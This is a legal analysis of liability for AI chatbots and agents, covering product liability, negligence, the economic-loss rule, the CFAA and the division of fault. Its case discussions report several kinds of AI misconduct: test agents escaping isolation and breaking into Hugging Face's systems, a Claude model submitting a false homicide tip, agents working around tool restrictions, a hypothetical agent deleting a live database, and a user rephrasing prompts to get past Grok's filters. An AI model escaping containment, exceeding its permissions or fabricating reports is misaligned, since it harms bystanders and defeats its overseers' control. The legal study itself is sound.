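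But a chatbot is far easier to test than a drug, because nobody can repeat a pregnancy without the medicine. An expert with access to the original model can load the conversation up to the disputed reply, generate a thousand answers, then remove one instruction and generate a thousand more. If the harmful type of reply appears 400 times with the instruction and 50 times without it, the objection that nobody can find the responsible line of code becomes much weaker. The test also uses the plaintiff's own conversation, so the company cannot dismiss the result as an average over other people.

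Long transcripts further weaken the objection. A single cruel answer could be due to chance, but months of replies that all favour secrecy are hard to explain that way. An expert still could not treat forty harmful replies in one conversation as forty independent pieces of evidence, because the model generates each reply from text that includes the earlier ones. Different early answers would probably also have changed what the user wrote next.

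The objection is still serious when the complaint is about training. An expert can delete an instruction in seconds but cannot remove the effects of thousands of human ratings from a finished model. Unless the developer has versions from before and after the change, as OpenAI did with the withdrawn update, a plaintiff would have to rely on smaller experiments or the developer's internal comparisons. Even the simpler test of deleting an instruction is possible only if the company has kept the model the user talked to, along with its instructions and settings.

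## Agents that take actions they were not told to take

When a chatbot's words lead to a death, the developer can argue that a person read them and chose to act, and that this choice broke the chain of causation. An agent can delete a file or enter a computer system before anyone knows what it is doing, in which case the chain from output to harm is much shorter.

An action is also harder to defend as speech. A command to delete a file is text, but the loss comes from the computer carrying it out. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A developer has a better free-speech argument if the agent's action is itself a message, such as an email or a review.

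The injured party faces other obstacles instead. It may have no contract with anyone involved, and its loss is often purely financial, whereas courts developed product liability law to address bodily injury and property damage.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. KQED explained that the models had been told to hack but had not been told to break into another company's servers. Agents running on the models left an environment that OpenAI had meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets.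 It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of state law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored and contained its tests. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations. Hugging Face is not a party, and the penalties would go to public funds.

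Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the others affected. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about before the July attack could have warned it, so the total of more than 80 is weaker evidence of foreseeability than it looks.

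OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Arguing that other labs have the same problem could backfire as a legal defence, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a failing that a whole industry shares is not necessarily an excuse, and a danger that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. Senators have since proposed new rules for such incidents, but California's case rests on existing law, and no court appears to have ruled on its claims.

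### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, got around limits on a web tool, and reached data that its owners had restricted or charged for. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to "persistence", where a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop.

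The Philadelphia case does not fit that explanation well. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through its form, suggesting that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. Anthropic discovered the submission only on 28 September and told the police in October.

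The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that they "did not rule out form submissions". A company could therefore argue that the model stayed within its instructions. But a reasonable person who asks for sample tasks on webpages is not asking for false evidence in a murder inquiry, and nobody writing a list of prohibitions would think of everything. The tip was excess output, but it did no measurable damage, and a negligence claim requires damage.

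How often agents take such actions is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four intrusions into outsiders' systems, all of which it already knew about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Neither figure measures how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where the model may have had no internet access, while the Institute gave the model a hacking task and internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards.

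The four intrusions also show that an unauthorised action may start with a human mistake. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and left it connected. If a model attacks a target it has reason to think is imaginary, it has arguably followed its instructions, and the strongest complaint is against whoever set up the test.

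### Whether anyone supplied a product

Section 402A applies to a seller whose product reaches a user, and the Third Restatement applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions that OpenAI was running for itself and had not offered to anyone. A strict-liability claim over the attack would therefore probably fail, even if the court accepted that software is a product.

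Hugging Face could reply that the reasons for strict liability still apply, because OpenAI was better placed to prevent the damage or insure against it, and Hugging Face was as helpless as the bystander in *Elmore*. But in *Elmore*, American Motors had sold the car. If one of its engineers had crashed a prototype on the way back from a test track, the victim would have sued over the driving or the decision to use a public road. Negligence law already covers those claims, so courts have little reason to extend product liability.

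A manufacturer can supply a product without selling it. In *Delaney v. Towmotor Corp.* (1964), the Second Circuit applied strict liability to a forklift that the manufacturer had lent to a dockworker's employer to try out. By that reasoning, a developer that gives a model to an outside tester may have supplied it, so strict liability is more arguable in the UK exercise than in OpenAI's internal one. The developer would answer that the tester knew the model lacked its usual safeguards and chose to connect it to the internet.

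The false tip falls between these cases. Anthropic had been selling access to Claude Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, but here it was using the model itself. A claim by the police would still be mainly about Anthropic's conduct as a user. The episode could be more useful to a customer who later sues over similar behaviour by the same model, because it suggests that a design Anthropic sold tends to act this way. The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's released products, because OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' versions include.

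A state can plead product liability when a product is on the market. Florida's suit over ChatGPT has two product-liability counts and two negligence counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. California pleaded neither product liability nor negligence over Hugging Face. One reason may be that no product was sold, though a state that wants to stop a practice also has less need for claims designed to compensate injured people.

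Negligence law fits accidents in testing because it concerns the company's conduct. Under the Hand formula, a court would compare the likely damage from an escape with the burden of preventing it, for instance by keeping the test off the internet and having someone monitor it. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that the burden is bearable. A plaintiff who relied on negligence in California could not use *Ault*, so the jury might not hear about safeguards OpenAI added later, but it could still hear about Anthropic's.

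A plaintiff might also invoke strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, a separate doctrine that does not require a sale. But in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the Seventh Circuit refused to apply it to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. If isolation and monitoring would have contained the agents, as California contends, the same reasoning would support applying negligence instead.

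### The economic-loss rule

Suppose the owner of an online bicycle shop asks a coding agent to fix a small bug that rounds discounts to the wrong penny. The agent finds the same error in old orders. Without being asked, it tries to rebuild those records, deletes the live database and cannot restore it. The shop loses three years of orders and customer details. Partly reconstructing them and losing sales in the meantime costs the shop $200,000, but nobody is hurt and the computers still work.

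This time the company clearly supplied the agent, but the shop faces the economic-loss rule, which generally stops a buyer from using product liability to recover purely financial losses. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a man bought a truck for his haulage business. It bounced violently and eventually overturned when its brakes failed, but he was unhurt. The California Supreme Court let him recover the money he had paid and his lost profits because the manufacturer had broken an express warranty, but said that strict liability would not cover those losses. The court reasoned that a manufacturer is liable in tort for physical injuries, but is responsible for how a product performs in the buyer's business only if it has agreed to be. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for shipping in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where defective turbines had damaged only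 themselves.

Despite this rule, a buyer can recover in tort if the product damages other property. In *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002), the California Supreme Court let homeowners sue the makers of defective windows for damage to the walls and floors around them. The bicycle shop's database existed before the shop began using the agent and was not part of what the agent's maker sold. If data counts as property for this purpose, the shop can sue the maker in tort for destroying the database.

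Courts have considered whether data loss is physical damage mostly in insurance disputes, and they disagree. In 2000 a federal judge in Arizona held that a distributor had suffered "physical damage" when a power cut erased its computers' programming. Three years later, in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance*, a California appeals court found no "direct physical loss" when a company lost data in a database crash during an update. Those judges were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision controls a tort claim. The shop has the better argument in principle. If a defective heater had burned a paper order book, the owner could sue in tort, even though almost all of the book's value lay in what was written in it. But *Ward* is close enough to these facts that a developer would cite it.

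If the shop loses on this point, it has to rely on its contract. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the past year. At $200 a month, the shop would get $2,400 of its $200,000. Defenders of the rule say buyers can negotiate, insure themselves or pay more for a better promise. A bank buying agents for a thousand programmers can do that. A shop owner who clicks "accept" has little chance to negotiate, though she can still buy insurance or keep her own backups.

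Strangers cannot protect themselves by contract, and they also face limits on recovering financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a leak drove thousands of households from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for purely economic losses. It feared that liability would have no sensible limit, since one accident can cost almost everyone nearby money. A claim by Hugging Face would be stronger because the agents entered its own systems, but the wages it spent on the investigation would still look like a financial loss. Police departments may face a further obstacle. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a city recover the cost of an emergency response to a derailment, so a department that spent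 a week on a false tip might have to bear the expense.

### Both design tests on the deleted database

If the court treats the data as property, the shop could begin with the consumer-expectations test. Its case resembles *Akers*, in which a dockboard flew apart, because anyone who asks an agent to fix a rounding error expects the database to remain intact. An agent that erases three years of orders without asking is less safe than an ordinary desktop computer, which asks for confirmation before permanently erasing files. Computers have done this for decades, and the shop can point to the confirmation prompt as the safety feature that *Harcourt* requires.

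If the owner had turned off confirmations so that the agent could work overnight, the developer's best answer would be that she could hardly say she expected it to ask. That answer would be much weaker if the agent had shipped with confirmations off. The court might also regard a coding agent as a specialised product and allow expert evidence about what programmers expect.

Applying the risk-utility test requires figures, and these are invented. Suppose customers give the agent 50 million tasks a year and it destroys a database in one of every million. At $200,000 each, those 50 incidents cost $10 million a year. The plaintiff proposes three alternative designs.

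With narrow permissions, the agent can edit code and work on a copy of the data, but cannot change the live database unless the user allows it. This prevents 80% of the losses. One task in a hundred needs wider access, and granting it costs the user $1 in time.

A confirmation step makes the agent stop before any irreversible action and describe what it is about to do. One task in fifty involves such an action, and reading the message costs the user 25 cents. The confirmation step prevents only 70% of the losses, because some users will approve without reading.

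An automatic backup before each of those steps costs 50 cents. It reduces the loss from $200,000 to $5,000, the cost of a short closure, though it does not stop the deletion.

| Alternative design | Loss prevented per year | Burden per year | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | $8 million | $500,000 | Damage within the area the user has opened |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | $7 million | $250,000 | Requests that users approve without reading |
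| Automatic backups | $9.75 million | $500,000 | Leaked data and messages already sent |

Each of these designs would have been worth adopting and would probably have spared this shop most of its loss. The plaintiff needs to prove only one, but she should avoid proposing a design so strict that the agent must ask before every step. If an average task had 20 steps, users would have to answer a billion questions a year, at a cost of $250 million. They would soon stop reading the questions, and nobody could leave the agent to work overnight.

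The test also does not necessarily require all three precautions. With backups in place, the remaining losses are only $250,000 a year. Adding confirmations would prevent $175,000 of that for a burden of $250,000, so a company with good backups could reasonably omit them if deleted data were the only danger. But backups cannot recall a false police tip or undo an intrusion into a stranger's system, so relying on them alone would protect customers better than bystanders. Permissions and confirmations become much more valuable when those harms are included.

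All three designs are feasible. Programmers have long used restricted accounts and backups, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that can intercept an agent's action before it takes effect. The classifier watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, and when it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It does not look for deleted databases, and its usefulness would depend on its error rates, but it is strong evidence that developers can insert a check between an agent's decision and the result.

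The developer would also argue that the shop should have kept its own backup. That could reduce what the shop recovers, depending on how the court divides fault, but it does not make the design safe. The shop has a strong case on these figures that the agent was defective, but the economic-loss rule is still the shop's greatest risk.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does

The Ninth Circuit considered responsibility for an agent's actions under a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, decided on 4 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on agents and the Act, which is the main US hacking statute. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses certain computers without authorisation and also allows civil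 suits.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were unwelcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March, a district judge granted Amazon an injunction, reasoning that the users' permission did not matter if Amazon had refused permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

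The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide who was using the tool. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity and receives instructions in return, but it reaches Amazon from the user's computer. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon. They were also reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that might criminalize people for using an agent to shop. Amazon's claim under California's hacking statute failed for the same reasons.

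The judges expressly left open "whether in other contexts, including tort claims, Perplexity can avoid liability" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the district court.

A developer might cite the ruling to argue that whatever an agent does is the user's act. That would not be enough to defeat a design-defect claim, because product liability normally assumes that someone other than the manufacturer was using the product. The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though George McGee was driving the car. Calling an agent a tool may even help an injured person, because tools can have defective designs.

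The ruling also concerned an agent that was doing what its user had asked. Suppose instead that a customer asks for the cheapest toilet paper and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's system to find the price. The customer has not intentionally accessed that system. If the agent works through her computer, as Comet's Assistant does, the developer may not have accessed the wholesaler's system either. The hacking statute might then apply to nobody. Negligence and product liability do not require intent, so they may be the wholesaler's main ways to get compensation, provided the economic-loss rule does not bar its claims.

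The Hugging Face attack involved no outside customer. OpenAI gave the instructions and ran the agents, so the reasoning that pointed to the user in Amazon's case would point to OpenAI. Intent is the harder question. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, reports a general view that the statute probably does not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, partly because no human decided to break in. He contrasts them with Robert Morris, who was convicted over a self-spreading program he released in 1988. Morris did not intend to cause so much damage, but he did intend his program to enter other people's computers.

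The ruling may influence how companies design agents. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to examine closely what a provider does to help its users, and to treat the provider as the responsible party once it crosses a line nobody has yet defined. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, sees a strong incentive to build agents that work through the user's own browser and devices. Such an agent may be able to reach everything its user can, including email, bank accounts and work files. A single unauthorised step could then do far more damage, so a developer that chose this design to avoid the hacking statute would have more reason to narrow the agent's permissions.

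## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

A model's developer, deployer and user can all be liable for the same injury. Most of the doctrines that determine who is liable, and for how much, predate computers, and many depend on whether the user asked for the harm.

Suppose a company that runs a dieting app licenses a general-purpose model and instructs it to set users ambitious goals. A woman with diabetes asks for a week of quick breakfasts. The app gives her the recipes, then urges her to start with a five-day fast. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

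### What each party caused

A party is liable only if its conduct was a factual cause of the injury, which usually means the injury would not have happened without it. The woman's request trivially meets that test, because the app would have written nothing if she had not asked. But a court wants to know what a party did wrong, and she did nothing wrong by asking for breakfasts. If she had hidden her diabetes and asked for a five-day fast, the companies could at least argue that the harmful idea was hers.

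The two companies are harder to separate. Running the request with and without the app's instructions, as an expert might in a suit over ChatGPT, tests only the deployer's choice. To test the developer's as well, the expert could repeat the experiment with a rival's model. These results are invented:

| Fasts recommended per 1,000 requests | Without the app's instructions | With the app's instructions |
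|---|---|---|
| Licensed model | 2 | 60 |
| Rival model | 1 | 5 |

Removing the instructions would eliminate 58 of the 60 harmful replies, or 97%. Switching to the rival model would eliminate 55, or 92%. Both figures are well over half, so each company probably caused the advice the woman received. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the harm depended on both the instructions and the model's exaggerated response to them. Both companies therefore remain in the case, but factual cause does not determine how to divide the damages between them.

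### Misuse, and xAI's suit against a user

Companies often argue that the user misused the product. In most states this defence fails if the maker should have foreseen the misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver was doing more than 100 miles an hour in a Ford-made Mercury Cougar when the tread came off a tyre that was unsafe above 85. The Fifth Circuit still held Ford responsible for failing to warn about the tyres, because Ford had marketed the car's performance to young drivers.

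xAI has taken the misuse argument further than any other AI company by suing a user. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reports that xAI accuses him of uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children and trying to turn them into explicit images. The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok.

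According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI says Harwood opened several accounts under false names, Grok refused his prompts, and he kept altering them to get around its moderation. In the complaint, quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, xAI also calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

If these allegations are true, Harwood is plainly to blame, but his guilt would not show that Grok's design was sound. The Next Web points out that, by xAI's own account, he rephrased the request until something worked. A plaintiff's expert would call that evidence of a weak filter. xAI also says it made 73,604 reports of suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, or nearly 380 a day up to the date of the suit. Those reports are evidence that xAI takes abuse seriously, but they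 also make it very hard to call the abuse unforeseeable.

Elon Musk's conduct adds to that difficulty. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that while users were having Grok put people in bikinis, Musk asked it for a bikini picture of himself and replied "perfect". A jury could treat this as promotion of the undressing feature, much as the Fifth Circuit treated Ford's advertising, although joking about a picture of oneself is very different from abusing children. The court appears not to have ruled in the Harwood case by early December.

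The misuse defence is much weaker when the output goes beyond the request. Someone who types a prompt for a festival video, or picks "spicy" from a menu the company wrote, has not misused anything. A tool that adds nudity by itself is also not "subject to user control" in any useful sense.

### A crime committed after the conversation

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, usually because nobody could have been expected to foresee it. Deliberate crimes often qualify, but generally not when the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless.

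The California Supreme Court applied that exception to reckless driving in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station sent a disc jockey around the city by car and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station had not told anyone to speed, but the court upheld the verdict against it because reckless driving was the very danger the contest created.

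OpenAI faces a harder version of this question over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, is suing the company in federal court for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August. Phoenix Ikner, the defendant in the criminal case, has pleaded not guilty.

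Joshi alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She also alleges that ChatGPT told him a shooting would attract more attention if it involved children. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity (IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*). In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn.

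The argument that the information was available from public sources concerns factual cause, since a student who wanted to know when the union was busy could have found out by looking through the door. It does not rebut a claim that the AI encouraged the user, because a search result does not respond to a person's doubts or praise his plan.

Florida case law gives each side something to cite on what OpenAI could have known. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man so drunk that a clerk had to help him with the form, and he shot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court let her sue the store. The clerk could see that the buyer was drunk, so Joshi needs to show that the conversations contained a warning sign too. OpenAI can cite *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), in which a Florida appeals court refused to require psychiatrists to warn their patients' potential victims.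 OpenAI would argue that if a psychiatrist who has examined a patient has no such duty, neither does a company whose software has exchanged messages with a user.

Joshi can answer that a design claim concerns how OpenAI built ChatGPT, not whether it should have telephoned her husband. That answer works for a complaint that ChatGPT encouraged violence, but less well for the safeguard she proposes, which is itself a system for warning people. Such a system would also produce many false alarms. If one conversation in 100 million preceded an attack, and the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, police would receive about 1,000 false reports for each attack. These figures are invented, but real attacks would be similarly rare.

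Much of the dispute depends on what Ikner asked. Reason objects to the word "advised" for the remark about children and argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. If Ikner asked what makes a shooting newsworthy, the remark answered his question, but if he asked only about the union's busy hours, it was excess output, and OpenAI would have great difficulty arguing that the idea came from him. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion to dismiss.

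### Suicide and the rules that Adam Raine allegedly broke

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they saw it as the person's free choice. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court recognised an exception for defendants whose negligence had caused an uncontrollable impulse, and a wider one for defendants who had intended to cause serious distress.

*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) shows how much the form of encouragement can matter. The parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records lost their suit. The court distinguished *Weirum* partly because a record does not urge particular listeners to act in real time. A chatbot can urge a particular user in real time, and it can adapt what it writes to the user's last message. If the user did not seek the encouragement, the user's choice looks even less free. These differences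 make *McCollum* a weaker defence for OpenAI than its subject suggests.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It relied on terms that barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. No court appears to have ruled on this defence.

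OpenAI's terms of use give it a weak contract argument, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts and the wrongful-death claim belongs to the parents. The terms can serve as evidence of misuse, but they can also count against OpenAI, because a company that forbids teenagers to discuss suicide with its product has foreseen that some will try. They may still help OpenAI show that Adam ignored warnings, which could reduce the damages.

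Rules on what users may ask are less of a defense for anything ChatGPT did unasked. A rule against asking about suicide methods does not excuse an offer to draft a suicide note. Adam's alleged bypassing of the safeguards may also have begun with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, it told him that it could discuss hanging if he was asking for "writing or world-building", which was close to telling him how to get past them.

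### Splitting the bill

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) extended this approach to strict liability cases in California. The driver, who had been drinking and was not wearing his seat belt, died when he was thrown from his car through a door with an allegedly defective latch. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could reduce the damages for his carelessness without eliminating the manufacturer's liability.

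The user's share of fault normally falls as the output goes further beyond the request. A jury might assign the woman with diabetes 10% for following advice her doctor would have rejected, but it is unlikely to assign her more because she wanted breakfast. Her share can decide the case in Florida, where a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault for her own injury recovers nothing in most such suits.

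State law also determines what happens if one company cannot pay. Suppose the woman's losses total $10 million, with $4 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $6 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 10% of the responsibility to her, 60% to the app company and 30% to the model's developer, but the app company is insolvent.

In Florida the developer pays only its own share, or $3 million. In a California negligence case it pays $3.6 million for the financial losses, which covers everything except the woman's 10%, and $1.8 million for pain and suffering, which is only its own 30%, for a total of $5.4 million. If the claim is strict liability and both companies supplied the same defective product, each is liable under *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997) for everything except the woman's share. The developer then pays $9 million and is unlikely to recover any of it from the app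 company.

Responsibility is divided differently when someone commits a deliberate crime. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a customer in a Wal-Mart car park, and the Florida Supreme Court would not let the businesses accused of poor security reduce their share by blaming him. It reasoned that a negligent party should not benefit from a crime that its negligence made foreseeable. Tesla could shift two-thirds of the blame to the driver in *Benavides* because the driver was careless and did not intend harm. If Joshi proves that the shooting was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's negligence, OpenAI might have to pay all her damages, including the shooter's share. Both sides therefore have much more at stake in the early dispute over foreseeability.

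### Suing the company behind the app

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why plaintiffs look for a second defendant. In *Garcia*, Sewell Setzer's mother also sued Google, and Judge Conway let her argue that Google had made a component of the app.

Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, a component supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in fitting the component into the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

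Google argued that Character.AI contained none of its proprietary parts and that it had not taken part in any integration. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that using technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google engineers first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and supplied chips and cloud services without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Judge Conway contrasted this with a case about a car-seat maker that had merely worked with Saturn on the design of its seats. Taking Garcia's allegations as true, she found them sufficient.

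The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. To show that knowledge, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier Google model. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim over terrorists' use of Twitter in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). But Twitter offered everyone the same service, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

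Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for what they build. Developers would then keep their models to themselves, leaving even fewer competitors in the market. He also notes that Google had no chance at that stage to present evidence of what it had done about the dangers its researchers described.

His fear is overstated for the route that depends on participation, since Conway relied on an unusually close relationship. Developers face more risk from the other route, under which a model that adds harmful advice when answering ordinary requests may be a defective component even if its developer has never heard of the app. That result seems fair, because a company that supplies a faulty airbag does not escape liability by knowing little about the car. The Restatement treats raw materials such as sand differently, since their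 safety depends almost entirely on what the buyer does with them. A model that only predicts text is somewhat like sand, but one that the developer has trained to converse, advise and refuse is much more like an airbag.

Investment alone should not make a company liable for a design defect. In the Florida State University case, Joshi alleges that Microsoft pressed OpenAI's developers to produce more advanced products at the expense of safety, according to IBTimes UK. Even if that is true, applying pressure as a shareholder is very different from building part of the product.

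In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early, so the settlement left the allegations against Google untested.

### When the deployer changes the design

Manufacturers are generally not responsible for dangers that somebody else adds later. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a 17-year-old worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that the company knew customers were cutting such holes.

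Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court let a claim continue against the maker of a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A jury could find that the maker had designed the forklift for use without the guard, in which case removing the guard would not have substantially altered the forklift.

A developer that offers a classifier with an off switch is like the forklift maker. If a deployer has to break the licence and retrain the model to remove its refusals, the developer is closer to the maker of the moulding machine. Writing system instructions is hardly a modification, because the developer provides a place for them and expects customers to use it. But it is still a design decision, and the deployer is responsible for it. If the app company had told the model never to mention doctors, a jury would probably blame that company for most of what followed.

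The developer also cannot avoid liability just by leaving safety to its customers. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), Ford said that its dealers did the final adjustments and inspections. The California Supreme Court held that Ford remained responsible for cars that left the dealer with a defect, and that the dealer was strictly liable too. By analogy, a developer's design may still be unsafe if the developer advises every deployer to add an output filter but knows that many will not.

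These rules are hardest to apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer loses control of them on release. In the Tennessee teenagers' suit, Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained its models on images of child sexual abuse and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies then built "nudify" apps on them. Stability AI can argue that those companies created the dangerous product. That argument is good if the companies had to train the models to undress people in images, but not if the models could already do so when Stability AI released them.

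### What contracts can and cannot move

Companies try to settle many of these questions in advance through their terms of use. But under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a disclaimer or waiver does not defeat a product-liability claim for harm to a person from a new product. The terms matter more for financial losses, such as the bicycle shop's, and for deciding where a dispute is heard.

xAI's terms send lawsuits to courts in Texas, and its attempts to enforce them have had mixed results. In August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to move a privacy suit by a Grok user, Austin Skaggs. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) reports that the notice was at the bottom of the sign-up page, in grey type on black, well away from the buttons. On the chat page, xAI said that it was directly beneath the box where users type, and the judge found "a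 lot of empty space" there instead. She held that Skaggs had not had reasonable notice and so had never agreed.

In the class action over Grok's images, xAI said that three plaintiffs had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about X's terms. According to KQED, their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no picture of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes. Judge Pitts refused to transfer that case as well.

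The company did better against Ashley St. Clair. She argued that X's terms were irrelevant because she was suing over images of her, not over her own use of the platform (Fortune, 2026). But she conceded that she had seen the terms, and in June a New York federal judge enforced the Texas clause, according to PPC Land. xAI has also sued her in Texas for breaking the terms by filing in New York. *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says* (Curley, 2026) reports that she asked the court to dismiss that suit.

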